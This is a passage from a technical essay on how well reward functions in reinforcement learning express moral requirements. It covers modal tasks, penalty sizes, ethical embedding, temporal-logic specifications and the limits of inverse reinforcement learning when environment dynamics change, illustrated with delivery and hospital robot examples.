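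In discussing completeness, Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) link virtue ethics to Chang's doubts about comparing values and treat the choice of axioms for goals as an open question.

A designer who rejects continuity can still write a specification that does not depend on P, but it needs more than one number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner to sequences of decisions. Without continuity, rewards become lists of numbers, and the agent uses the second number only when the first is tied. Under the paper's "Safety First" axiom, one outcome is infinitely bad, so a gamble with any chance of it is worse than every gamble with none.

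Treating an injury as infinitely bad gives the delivery robot something close to the absolute duty never to risk one. But if waiting carried a one-in-a-million risk of injury and turning back carried none, the robot would turn back every time and never deliver a parcel.

### Tasks about what could have happened

Some requirements concern what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". They represent such a task with a modal reward, which depends on the transition probabilities P as well as the state and the action.

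In a single environment, a designer can replace a modal reward with an ordinary one by substituting that environment's dynamics, P. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward matches the modal reward's ranking of policies in every environment, except where some fixed reward would have given the same rankings. The result follows almost immediately from their definitions, so its importance depends on whether real moral requirements vary with P in this way.

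The following case suggests that no single ordinary reward can express some moral goals across several environments. A hospital robot takes a patient to one of two waiting rooms, where she stays all afternoon. The designer wants the robot to be able to bring her back at any time. In one building the door of the west room locks behind them, and in another the door of the east room does, so the robot should choose the east room in the first building and the west room in the second. But nobody tries to leave, so an afternoon in a given room is the same sequence of states and actions in both buildings. An ordinary reward gives identical histories the same total, so whichever room earns more in one building also earns more in the other. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues does not solve this problem, because preferences over histories cannot reflect a difference that never appears in any history.

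The designer could move the locks, which vary between environments, from P into the robot's state. A fixed reward could then penalise leaving a patient behind a locked door. This works only for facts that the designer has anticipated and the robot can observe.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* sketches a more general method in an appendix but does not implement it. The agent learns a side task, such as returning to the start, alongside its main one. Let V(s′) be the most reward the agent could get on the side task from the next state s′. The method multiplies the main reward by tanh(V(s′)), which is zero when V(s′) is zero and approaches 1 as V(s′) grows. The agent therefore gets no reward for a step that makes it impossible to return to the start.

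To instruct the agent never to enter a state from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one, the designer can instead subtract V(s′) from the reward. The side task then gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a discount factor of, for example, 0.7. If the agent could enter an unsafe state only once and could reach it with certainty, the penalty would be 1 when that state is one step away, 0.7 at two steps and 0.49 at three.

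The agent learns V from experience, so if P changes and the agent is re-optimised, it learns a new V. Its rewards change but the formula behind them stays the same, much as Cohen's derived rules change while the principle behind them does not. Skalse and Abate also argue that modal instructions may make behaviour more robust. If a simulation underestimates some dangers, an agent that learned in it to avoid risky states should be safer in the real world than one that learned to avoid only unsafe states.

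### Rewards with several components

A designer might prefer to keep a separate reward for each value or each person affected. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can replace several only if it ranks policies by a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Suppose each person has their own reward, and the designer wants to maximize the worst-off person's total. No single reward ranks policies by that goal, even in one environment, unless the same person is worst off under every policy.

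They prove a similar limit for risk aversion. If γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward reproduces any of the standard risk-averse utility functions across all possible trajectories. One exception is an environment that branches like a tree, with a single path to each final state, where the designer can attach the risk-averse value to the final states. But they warn that this reward would no longer produce the same behaviour in a different environment.

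Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, uses rewards with several components, and a policy passes if its value on each component reaches that component's threshold. In any given environment, such a reward can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy has the same ρ as an unacceptable one. The reward never needs more components than there are unacceptable policies.

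Miura's worked example solves the task of taking opposite actions in two states. Suppose two kinds of dispute between Ann and Ben alternate forever, and γ is 0.9. Each verdict for Ben adds 1 to the reward's first component and −1 to its second, and verdicts for Ann add nothing. The discounted totals of the two components must be at least 2 and −8, so Ben's discounted total must lie between 2 and 8. It is 0 if Ann always wins and 10 if Ben always wins. If each wins one kind of dispute, it is about 5.3 when Ben wins the first dispute and 4.7 when Ann does.

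These results hold for one environment at a time. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) has the same limit. It compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, and counts method A as at least as expressive as method B if, in every environment, A can produce every ranking of policies that B can. The designer may write a new specification for each environment, so the comparison does not show whether a specification written for one environment would carry over to another.

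Miura's thresholds can fail when P changes. If the first kind of dispute becomes nine times as common as the second, the two policies that passed before give Ben a total of about 9 or about 1, and both now fail. Limits of 0.5 and 9.5 would work in both environments. But if one kind of dispute becomes rare enough, any fixed limits that exclude 0 and 10 will exclude these two policies too. In this case the list of acceptable policies may be wrong, since a robot that decides nine out of ten disputes for Ben is hardly fair to Ann.

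## Calculations of how large a moral penalty must be

A designer who settles for a single reward still has to choose its numbers. For the delivery robot, the important one is the penalty for an injury. If the penalty is c, pushing past a bystander is worth 10 − pc on average and waiting is worth 9, so the robot waits only if

c > 1/p.

The penalty must exceed 2 if half of all pushes injure someone (p = 0.5), and 25 if one in 25 does (p = 0.04). The required penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite penalty makes the robot wait at every p above zero.

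A finite penalty limits the risk the robot will take. With a penalty of 100, the robot never pushes when the chance of injury is above 1%. A designer can therefore choose the highest tolerable risk and calculate the penalty from it. But this limits the risk of each push, not the total number of injuries. A robot that pushes past 1,000 people a day, with a 0.9% risk of injury each time, injures about nine of them.

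The ceiling also depends on how long bystanders take to move on, which is another part of P. If they take five steps, waiting is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. Pushing immediately then gains the robot 4.1 points over waiting instead of 1, so with a penalty of 100 it would accept a risk of injury of up to 4.1%, rather than 1%. To keep the ceiling at 1%, the designer would have to raise the penalty to about 410. A penalty of 1,000 would keep it at or below 1% for any wait, because even by waiting forever the robot would lose only the 10 points for the delivery.

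Someone with an outcome-based view may accept the higher risk. Most people think an ambulance may take risks that a parcel van may not, and a longer delay is a larger loss, which can justify more risk. However, this defence works only if the numbers match real losses. If the designer chose γ = 0.9 because it made training easier, a parcel that arrives five steps late has not lost 41% of its value. On a duty-based view, a bystander's claim not to be injured does not weaken because the robot would otherwise wait longer. Even someone who tolerates risks below 1% could object that the limit has moved.

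### Penalties on acts

If the designer penalises the push itself, whether or not it hurts anyone, the required penalty does not depend on p. Pushing is then worth 10 − c, where c is the penalty. A value of c above 1 is enough for a one-step wait, and a value above 10 is enough for any wait.

Similar reasoning applies to longer tasks. Suppose the task reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, every state offers at least one permissible act, and each forbidden act carries a penalty of c. From a forbidden act onward, the agent can collect at most 1/(1 − γ) in discounted task rewards. An agent that performs only permissible acts collects at least 0. If c is greater than 1/(1 − γ), a forbidden act therefore always gives the agent a lower return than permissible acts would, whatever the transition probabilities are. This bound is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

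This is a strong guarantee for someone who believes in absolute duties, although the robot will also wait when pushing could hurt nobody.

### Ethical embedding

Larger tasks have too many policies for anyone to work out the penalty by hand. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) gives the algorithm that ethical embedding uses to calculate the penalty. The algorithm starts with three rewards: R₀ is for the agent's own task, R_N is negative when the agent breaks a moral requirement, and R_E is positive when it does something praiseworthy. Each policy's values under these rewards are V₀, V_N and V_E.

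A policy counts as ethical if it has the highest possible V_N and also the highest possible V_E. An ethically optimal policy has the highest V₀ among the ethical ones. The algorithm looks for an ethical weight w such that every best policy under the single reward

R₀ + w × (R_N + R_E)

is ethically optimal. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight exists whenever at least one ethical policy does. As w rises, any unethical policy eventually falls behind an ethical one. A finite environment has a finite number of policies that do not randomise, so some finite weight is large enough to beat all the unethical ones.

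Their example is a small game in which rubbish blocks an agent's way to its goal. The agent gets 20 for being at the goal and −1 at other times. It also gets a moral reward of 10 for pushing the rubbish into a bin, or −10 for throwing it at another agent. Three policies matter:

| Policy | Task value | Moral value | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | below 0.24 |
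| Harms nobody but ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Puts the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Using the bin instead of ignoring it lowers task value by 2.27 − 0.59 = 1.68 and raises moral value by 2.4, so the agent will prefer to use the bin only if the moral weight w exceeds 1.68/2.4 = 0.7. An agent trained with a weight of 0.71 learned to use the bin.

In general, the weight must exceed the ratio of task value gained to moral value lost for every unethical policy. For the delivery robot, with a moral reward of −1 per injury, pushing gains 1 and loses p, so the weight must again exceed 1/p. The transition probabilities affect the required weight through these values. If half of all attempts to use the bin failed but took just as long, the moral gain in the game would fall from 2.4 to 1.2, and the weight would have to exceed 1.4.

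The guarantee covers only the best policies, so an agent whose training stops before it finds one may still behave badly. The guarantee also takes the moral rewards as given. "Ethical" means the best moral score available, so if every route through a new building injures someone, the least harmful route counts as ethical.

A change in P can also leave no ethical policy. Suppose R_E rewards rescuing people from a river and R_N penalises pushing people off a bridge. If the only way to reach a drowning person in time is to push past someone on the bridge, the policy with the most rescues is not the one with the fewest pushes. No policy then has both the highest V_E and the highest V_N, so the theorem does not apply.

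Later work has varied the number of moral rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) restates the guarantee for a single moral reward. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several moral values ranked by priority, and shows that a simulated car behaves differently when the ranking changes.

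### Recalculating the weight

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* applied ethical embedding to a robot that delivers packages across a river, rescues people who fall in, and should not push anyone off a bridge. Moving the place where people fell in from the shore to a bridge raised the required weight from 1.95 to 2.2. In another pair of worlds, moving a stationary person from the left bridge to the right one raised it from 1.95 to 2.49. Keeping the old weight would have lost the guarantee in both cases.

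The agents did badly after these moves. In the first new world, an agent trained in the old one rescued only 61 of the 791 people who fell in. But its policy was frozen, so its failure is not evidence about the old weight. The thesis does not report re-optimising an agent with that weight.

The required weight also depends on which states the agent can reach. In one version of the river world, a weight of 0.53 was enough if the robot always started in the same place, but covering every state required 3.56. The highest weight was needed one step from the delivery point, where turning back to rescue someone meant giving up a nearly certain reward. New dynamics that brought the robot into such states could therefore raise the required weight.

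In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025), two environments differ only in P. Five agents gather apples, and each needs 40 to survive. Efficient agents succeed in picking up an apple 85% of the time and inefficient ones 15% of the time. The moral reward encourages agents with enough apples to donate the surplus. The smallest adequate weight the search found was 2.5 when two of the five agents were efficient, and about 1.72 when four were. With two efficient agents, a weight of 2.34 was too small, so 1.72 would probably have failed as well.

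A designer who knows all the environments in advance can use the largest weight that any of them requires, because raising a weight that already works never makes an unethical policy the best one. A weight of 2.5 should therefore work for both groups of apple gatherers. For the delivery robot, a largest weight exists only if p has a lowest possible value above zero.

However, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues found that weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' success at their own task and barely improved their moral score. Finding the right weight also takes a lot of computation. They had to train the agents seven times for each environment, and the original algorithm had not finished after two hours on a slightly larger map of the river world.

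### A task that no penalty expresses

Sometimes raising the penalty makes behaviour worse. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that should maximise its chance of reaching a goal without ever entering a bad state. The agent can take route 1, which always passes through a bad state for one step before reaching the goal, or route 2, which usually reaches the goal without entering a bad state but with probability p leaves the agent in one forever. Route 1 never succeeds, so the agent should take route 2 whenever p is below 1.

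Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each step in a bad state carries a penalty of r, and γ is 0.8. Being stuck in a bad state forever then carries a total discounted penalty of r/(1 − γ) = 5r. If route 2 leads to being stuck with probability p, its expected penalty is 5pr, compared with r for route 1 (both discounted by one step). At p = 0.1, route 2 has half the penalty of route 1, and any r above 0.16 makes it the better choice. At p = 0.3, route 2 has 1.5 times the penalty of route 1, so increasing r makes route 2 even worse by comparison. Once p reaches 0.2, no value of r makes route 2 the better choice.

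Whether this is a moral failure depends on what the designer cares about. If each step in a bad state injures someone, then at p = 0.3 route 1 causes fewer injuries on average, and a designer who judges actions by their outcomes would favour it. One who thinks the agent should do its best never to injure anyone would favour route 2. A designer who already knows that route 2 is right can reward the agent for choosing it, but Littman and colleagues aim to describe a task without working out the right actions first.

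The proposed remedy is a task language called geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL). The designer writes a formula such as "avoid bad states until you reach the goal", and a program turns it into extra states that record whether the agent has broken the rule. The agent earns 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so it takes route 2 at any p below 1. The formula also has a fixed chance of expiring at each step. Without expiry, a rule such as "stay in a good state forever" could not be learned in some environments, because no finite number of trials can distinguish a perfectly safe state from one that is very slightly unsafe.

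The extra memory increases the number of states in the grid problem from 25 to 98. Also, once the agent has entered one bad state, it has already failed, so it has no reason to avoid a second. This would be a serious flaw if the bad states represented injuries.

Expiry brings back the trade-off between speed and safety. Suppose the delivery robot's formula is "injure nobody until the parcel is delivered" and it expires with probability 0.1 at each step. If pushing injures someone with probability p, it satisfies the formula with probability 1 − p. Waiting satisfies it with probability 0.9, so the robot pushes whenever p is below 10%. An ordinary penalty of 10 gives the same result. A slower expiry would lower this threshold, but the robot would need more accurate estimates of the transition probabilities. The formula means the same thing in every environment, but the robot's behavior still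 depends on those probabilities.

### Few violations on average or few bad episodes

With a fixed penalty per violation, the expected penalty depends only on the average number of violations, not on how they are spread across episodes. Ten episodes with one violation each have the same average as nine with none and one with ten. A change in the dynamics P can alter the spread without altering the average. For example, a robot behaves the same way whether one push in 100 injures one person or one in 1,000 injures ten, because the average is the same.

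Singh and colleagues compared ways of controlling the average number of violations and their spread across episodes in Craftax. One method raises the penalty during training whenever the average is too high. Another counts the game's score in each episode only while the agent stays within a set number of violations. Among agents with similar average scores under the rule against killing harmless animals, the share of episodes with more than one killing was 13.8% with a fixed penalty weight, 1.3% with the limit on the average and 0.4% with the per-episode method.

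The per-episode agent needs a running total of its violations. To check whether this extra information explained the result, Singh and colleagues gave the same total to an agent with a fixed weight. That agent's worst episodes hardly improved, so the result came from the objective rather than the extra information.

The per-episode agent still killed an animal in about half of its episodes, because it was allowed one killing and a killing added more to its score than it took away. When the designers allowed none, the gap between the methods nearly disappeared, which makes sense because killings can average zero only if no episode has any. Both the strictest per-episode method and the largest fixed weights brought killings close to zero and lowered the score by about 6 points out of 37.

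Singh and colleagues argue that the spread of harm across episodes matters because good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. A utilitarian could agree and still not care about the spread, since ten dead animals are equally bad in one episode or in ten. The argument is stronger when an episode is one person's encounter with the agent, because the worst episodes are then those in which it harms that person repeatedly. The experiments did not vary the game's dynamics, so they do not show whether the per-episode limit would hold up better than a weight when P changes.

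### Weights, constraints and strict priority

The delivery robot example shows how P affects these approaches differently. In the table, the robot follows one of four instructions and re-optimises in each environment. The limit in the second row applies to the average over all the bystanders the robot meets.

| Instruction | p = 50%, one-step wait | p = 2%, one-step wait | p = 2%, five-step wait | p = 0.5%, one-step wait | p = 0, one-step wait |
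|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 per injury | Waits | Waits | Pushes | Pushes | Pushes |
| At most one injury per 100 bystanders | Pushes past 2% | Pushes past 50% | Pushes past 50% | Pushes | Pushes |
| Fewest injuries first, then speed | Waits | Waits | Waits | Waits | Pushes |
| Penalty of more than 10 per push | Waits | Waits | Waits | Waits | Waits |

In the second row, the limit applies to the average, so an agent that gains from violations will violate as often as the limit allows. Even in the most dangerous building, the robot pushes past one bystander in 50 and injures one in 100, while a fixed penalty of 100 would have prevented all injuries there. The limit acts as a penalty that adjusts to P. Whenever p is above 1%, this penalty settles at 1/p, the value at which pushing and waiting are equally good. This keeps the injury rate from rising above 1%, but only if the robot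 retrains after P changes.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) describes another method that adjusts weights automatically. Adding up the rewards of different moral theories gives too much influence to whichever theory uses larger numbers. To correct this, "variance voting" divides each theory's scores by how much they typically vary between actions, then multiplies them by the designer's degree of belief in the theory. If the delivery robot faces only this one choice, and one theory counts speed while the other counts injuries, p cancels out. The robot waits if the designer has more confidence in the theory that counts injuries, and pushes if not. But a risk of one in 100 then counts as much as a risk of one in two.

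A hard constraint that bans pushing outright does not depend on P, but one that blocks acts when the predicted risk is too high does depend on it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* trained a network to block moves that were likely to push someone off a bridge. After the stationary person was moved to the other bridge, the old filter failed to detect the danger, and the agent pushed someone off 438 times in 1,000 episodes. A retrained filter stopped the pushing, but the agent then reached its destination in only 586 episodes, because the rest of its policy still directed it to the blocked bridge. After the rest of the policy was also retrained, the agent reached its destination in every episode.

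Strict priority has no weight to recalculate when P changes. Ethical embedding translates strict priority into a single reward for one environment. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues first train agents with strict priority, then search for a weight that reproduces the agents' behaviour. They need a single reward because other people may train agents in the same environment with ordinary algorithms, which accept only one. A designer who controls the training could keep the strict priority and retrain in each new environment. The best policy would still depend on P, since P determines which policy causes the fewest injuries.

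Strict priority can also demand too much. In one version of the river world, a person was in the water but in no danger. The robot could have made a small detour to deliver its package on the way to the rescue, but it took the shortest route to the person.

Ranking one duty above another does more harm. The thesis also tested an agent that always put rescuing people ahead of not pushing them. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent saved 761 people in 1,000 trials and pushed 456 off the bridge. At 30%, it saved 413 and pushed 450. The thesis counts this consistency as an advantage, because an agent with weighted rewards might suddenly change its behaviour when the chance of drowning rises from 10% to 11%. But it also acknowledges that the priority may ought to change at some chance of drowning. When there was always time to wait, an agent with weighted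 rewards let the bridge clear first, rescued everyone and pushed nobody.

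## Proofs that a moral reward learned in one environment can fail in another

A designer who cannot decide how large the penalty for an injury should be could try to learn it from people who already behave well. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning. It starts from the behaviour of an expert and finds a reward that would explain it. For example, a designer could record a considerate hospital porter in a busy corridor, infer how much the porter minds injuries compared with delays, and train robots on the inferred reward. The recordings show only what to do in that building, but a reward that captured the porter's concerns might also work in buildings the porter has never entered. (The porter's morality must be something that a reward can express, which already rules out modal tasks.)

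To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner needs a model of how experts act on their rewards. Skalse and Abate study the three most common models. In the simplest, the expert always follows an optimal policy. In the second, called Boltzmann rationality, the expert makes mistakes, but worse mistakes are rarer. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking that action and then acting optimally, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. In the third, the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

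Suppose the porter has the same true reward as the delivery robot, so waiting is worth 9 and pushing is worth 8.5 when half of all pushes injure someone. With β = 4, a Boltzmann-rational porter waits 88% of the time. The learner can infer from that frequency that waiting is worth 0.5 more than pushing. If the porter always waited, the learner could infer only that waiting is better, not by how much.

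### Swapping the good and bad outcomes

Even a perfect record of the porter's behaviour in that corridor leaves the reward uncertain. The true reward for pushing is 10 if nobody gets hurt and 7 if someone does. A rival reward could swap these numbers, and at p = 0.5 pushing would still average 8.5 under both. A porter who disliked injuring people would therefore behave the same way there as one who enjoyed it.

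The difference appears when P changes. In a crowded ward where p = 0.9, pushing is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 under the true reward, so a re-optimised robot waits. Under the rival reward, pushing is worth 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.7, so the robot pushes and injures nine in ten of the people it passes.

Testing the rival reward in a safer building would not reveal that it is worse. At p = 0.2, a robot trained on the rival reward waits, while one trained on the true reward pushes, so the robot with the worse reward looks more considerate. That robot starts pushing only when p exceeds two thirds.

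The swap is an example of outcome redistribution. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by outcome redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, a) × R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × R₂(s, a, s′).

One outcome's reward can go up as long as the others go down enough to keep the average the same. An outcome with probability zero can have any reward, so if pushes never hurt anyone in the porter's building, the learned reward for an injury could be a million.

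### Moving rewards between steps

An observer also cannot detect potential shaping from behaviour. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ assigns a number to every state. Suppose Φ is −10 when the robot's path is clear and 0 in every other state. The reward for waiting for the bystander to move on changes from 0 to 0.9 × (−10) = −9, and the reward for delivering from the clear path changes from 10 to 20. The discounted total for waiting and then delivering is still −9 + 0.9 × 20 = 9.

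Along any sequence of states, each step adds γΦ(s′) and the next step subtracts the same amount once discounting is included, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's value from that state changes by this amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This argument does not depend on P, so potential shaping is harmless under any dynamics. Skalse and Abate also prove that the only way to change the reward while preserving preferences over all gambles between histories with the same starting state is to apply potential shaping, multiply the reward by a positive number, or do both.

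Shaping stops being harmless if the designer averages it over next states into a reward on states and actions. Suppose bystanders in the porter's building always move on after one step, so averaging there gives a flat reward of −9 for waiting. In a new building, one bystander in ten stays put at each step, and p is still 0.5. Under the true reward, waiting is now worth 8.90 and pushing 8.5, so the robot should wait. The shaped reward on next states also makes the robot wait, because it applies the −9 only when the path clears. The flat reward applies the −9 to every wait, which makes waiting worth only 7.91, so the robot pushes.

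The error in the reward for an action is γ times the change in the expected value of Φ after that action. After a wait, the expected value of Φ was −10 in the old building and is −9 in the new one. The shaping should therefore have subtracted 8.1 per wait, and the flat reward subtracts 0.9 too much.

### What the porter's behaviour does identify

Skalse and Abate prove that for Boltzmann-rational experts, and for those with a bonus for unpredictability, the reward is identifiable up to these two changes and no others. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ produce the same behaviour exactly when some Φ satisfies

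Σ P(s′ | s, a) × R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′)] − Φ(s)

for every s and a. Neither change affects how rewards rank policies under the P and γ of the training environment. With unlimited data and a correct model of the expert, the learned reward therefore ranks every policy there as the true reward does. A robot trained on it in the porter's own building would behave as well as one trained on the porter's true reward, even if the learner had picked the rival that rewards injuries.

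An expert who always acts optimally reveals less. The learner can find a reward with the same best policies in the training environment, but in all but the smallest environments it cannot recover the whole ranking of policies. The learner might correctly conclude that waiting is best and still rank pushing above turning back when the porter ranks them the other way around.

Even the best policies are identifiable only if the expert sometimes takes each action that is tied for best. Suppose a porter always steps aside to the left, though stepping right would be equally considerate. A learner could conclude that stepping right is wrong, and would then avoid it even in a building where the left side is often blocked.

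These results assume that the learner knows what the expert would do in every state, but recordings show only the states the expert visits. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the expert acts optimally, rewards in unvisited states can be almost anything, as long as they don't make it attractive to leave the expert's path. This is a problem for moral learning because good people avoid many of the situations in which morality is most demanding. For example, a porter who never knocks anyone over doesn't show the learner how to treat someone who has been knocked over.

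### Why a tiny change is enough

Skalse and Abate prove that this success does not extend to other environments. Let f(R, P) be the behaviour of an expert with reward R under dynamics P. If outcome redistribution under P₁ leaves that behaviour unchanged, as it does in all three models, then for any P₂ that differs from P₁ there are rewards R₁ and R₂ with

f(R₁, P₁) = f(R₂, P₁)

but different best policies under P₂. The learner may have found either one.

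Skalse and Abate give a stronger version that uses a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike in an environment and 1, the maximum, if they rank them in opposite orders. It also bounds the worst possible regret from above and below. They show that if P₂ differs from P₁ for even one action in one state, every set of rewards that fit the same behaviour under P₁ contains pairs of rewards whose distance under P₂ is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

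Suppose an agent moves on a grid where leaving one side brings it back on the opposite side. In the training environment the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work similarly. One reward gives 1 for each of these three moves. A second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If moves to the left have the opposite values, the agent does best by going right under either reward. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves straight, it does best by going left under the second reward. If a crowd were standing on the left, a robot that had learned the second reward while training to keep away from people would move towards them.

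Drying the floor is a large change, but a small one can do as much damage because the rival reward's values can be arbitrarily large. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever P₂ differs from P₁ for an action, reward can be redistributed to give that action any average reward under P₂.

Suppose the chance of injury, p, rises from 50% to 51%. A rival reward function that gives −66.5 for a harmless push and 83.5 for an injury averages 8.5 at p = 0.5, the same as the true reward. At p = 0.51 it averages 10, so the robot pushes. Raising p by one percentage point raises the average by one hundredth of the gap between the two values, which here is 150/100 = 1.5. Any smaller increase in p would have the same effect if the gap were large enough.

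The same reasoning applies to the discount factor γ, except that the rival rewards differ by potential shaping. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can go straight to its destination or pass through an intermediate state. Raising the reward for entering that state by γX and lowering the reward for leaving it by X doesn't change the value of either route under the original discount factor. Under a new one, the longer route gains or loses X times the difference between the two discount factors, and X can be any size. For the delivery robot, let Φ be −100 when the path is clear. Waiting then earns −90 and the later delivery earns 110, for a total value of −90 + 0.9 × 110 = 9. If the designer retrains the robot with γ = 0.89, waiting is worth 7.9 under the shaped reward and 8.9 under the true one. Pushing is worth 8.5 at p = 0.5, so a robot trained on the shaped reward pushes, while one trained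 on the true reward waits.

Skalse and Abate prove that a learned reward can fail after any change in the discount factor γ, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. This should worry designers, since many choose γ for convenience and nobody observes the discount factor a person actually uses.

### When the learner misjudges what the expert believes

So far the learner has known the dynamics under which the expert acted. If it is wrong about them, the reward it learns can fail even in the expert's own environment.

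Suppose the porter is overconfident. Half of all pushes injure someone, but the porter believes that only one in five does. The porter minds injuries as much as before, with a penalty of 3, so pushing seems to be worth 9.4, and with β = 4 the porter pushes 83% of the time. The learner knows the true injury rate and assumes that the porter does too. Even if it also knows that a harmless delivery is worth 10, it has to explain the value of 9.4 with a penalty c such that

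10 − 0.5c = 9.4,

which gives c = 1.2. The porter's factual mistake has become moral indifference. A robot trained on the learned reward pushes until the chance of injury exceeds five in six, whereas the porter's real values would stop it at one in three. If the learner had known what the porter believed, it would have recovered the correct penalty.

The error in this example is proportionate because only the penalty is unknown. When any reward is possible, Skalse and Abate prove that a learner with any error about the expert's dynamics, however small, has no guarantee of finding the best policies in any environment. It also can't guarantee a reward within less than half the maximum distance of the true one. If the learner assumes dynamics P₁ and the expert acts under P₂, the robot's environment must differ from at least one of them, so rewards that fit the same behaviour can again disagree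 there.

Misjudging β is less serious. The learner still ranks policies correctly in the training environment, because the error only multiplies the learned reward by a positive number. So a designer can be quite wrong about how often a porter slips up, but not about how dangerous the porter thinks the corridor is.

### Excluding the perverse rewards

All these failures are worst cases over every possible reward. Nobody who watched a porter wait politely would consider a reward of 83.5 for injuring someone, so simplicity or common sense might exclude such rewards.

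Skalse and Abate show that a learner's preference for certain rewards is not enough if the expert could have any reward. A learner that always chooses the kinder explanation will be wrong about a porter who enjoys injuring people. Knowing that the porter is kind is not enough either if the learner might still return a cruel reward. The designer has to ensure both that the true reward belongs to some restricted set and that the learner only returns rewards from that set. If the true reward belongs to the set with 95% probability, any guarantee that holds within the set holds with at least 95% probability.

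Some restrictions help a great deal. Let d be the reward for a harmless push minus the reward for an injurious one. Every reward that fits the porter's behaviour at p = 0.5 makes pushing worth

8.5 + (0.5 − p) × d.

If the designer requires only that an injury is never better than a harmless delivery, d cannot be negative. Pushing is then worth at most 8.5 in any corridor at least as dangerous as the porter's, so the robot always waits there. This guarantee does not extend to safer corridors. With p = 0.4, pushing is worth 8.8 under the true reward (d = 3) but 9.5 under a learned reward with d = 10. Under the learned reward, the robot would push and injure 40% of the people it met.

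Limiting the size of d protects against tiny changes in p. If d is between -20 and 20, a change of one percentage point in p moves the value of pushing by at most 0.2, too little to overcome waiting's lead of 0.5. If the designer knows that a harmless delivery is worth exactly 10, then an injurious one must be worth 7, and the value of pushing is fully determined. Data from several environments can also narrow the range of possible rewards.

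Simplicity is a less reliable guide. If the porter works in wide corridors where p = 0.2 and usually pushes, the simplest reward that fits is a flat 9.4 for pushing. Although nothing in this reward is perverse, it leaves out injuries, so the robot would keep pushing in more dangerous buildings.

Restricting the learner to rewards on states and actions leaves no separate outcomes to swap, but the learned reward can still fail when the dynamics change. Skalse and Abate note that their proof about changes in P no longer applies to this restricted set, but that shaping averaged over the old dynamics still fits the data. The example of the bystander who stays put shows that such shaping can make a robot push. And if the porter objects to pushing because of its outcomes, the true reward is not in the restricted set.

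### Learning from comparisons

A designer can show people pairs of short clips and ask which behaviour is better, instead of recording an expert. This avoids the problem of the swapped rewards, because people can see the outcomes. Someone who watches one push that hurts nobody and another that injures a bystander can say which is worse.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, under a standard model of noisy choices, unlimited comparisons of this kind identify the reward for every step that is possible in the training environment. The result depends on the noise, because how often people choose the larger reward depends on how much larger it is. With β = 1, they prefer a reward of 10 to one of 7 about 95% of the time, and 10 to 9 about 73% of the time. We can infer from these frequencies how much worse an injury is than a delay. If people never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only the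 order of the rewards, which is not enough to determine how much risk of injury is acceptable to avoid a delay.

In the model, people judge a clip only by what happens in it. Marklund and Van Roy argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) that people also judge where a clip is leading. In their example, a robot should reach treasure quickly and gets a reward of −1 for each step. One clip shows a single step and ends at the left edge of the grid, and another lasts two steps. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end may prefer the longer clip. Someone who thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, will prefer the shorter one. Both want the same thing but have different beliefs about P.

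Moral judgements can have the same problem. Suppose a clip ends just as the robot starts to push past a bystander. A viewer who thinks half of all pushes injure someone will value this clip at 8.5 and prefer one of the robot waiting, which is worth 9. A viewer who cares just as much about injuries but thinks only one push in ten causes one will value it at 9.7 and prefer the push. If the learner treats these choices as judgements of the act itself, it learns a flat reward for pushing that includes the viewer's estimate of the risk. A robot trained on the second viewer's choices will therefore push in every building, even where pushes injure people more often.

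Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring each clip by the rewards it contains plus V, the viewer's own estimate of what will follow:

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + V(final state).

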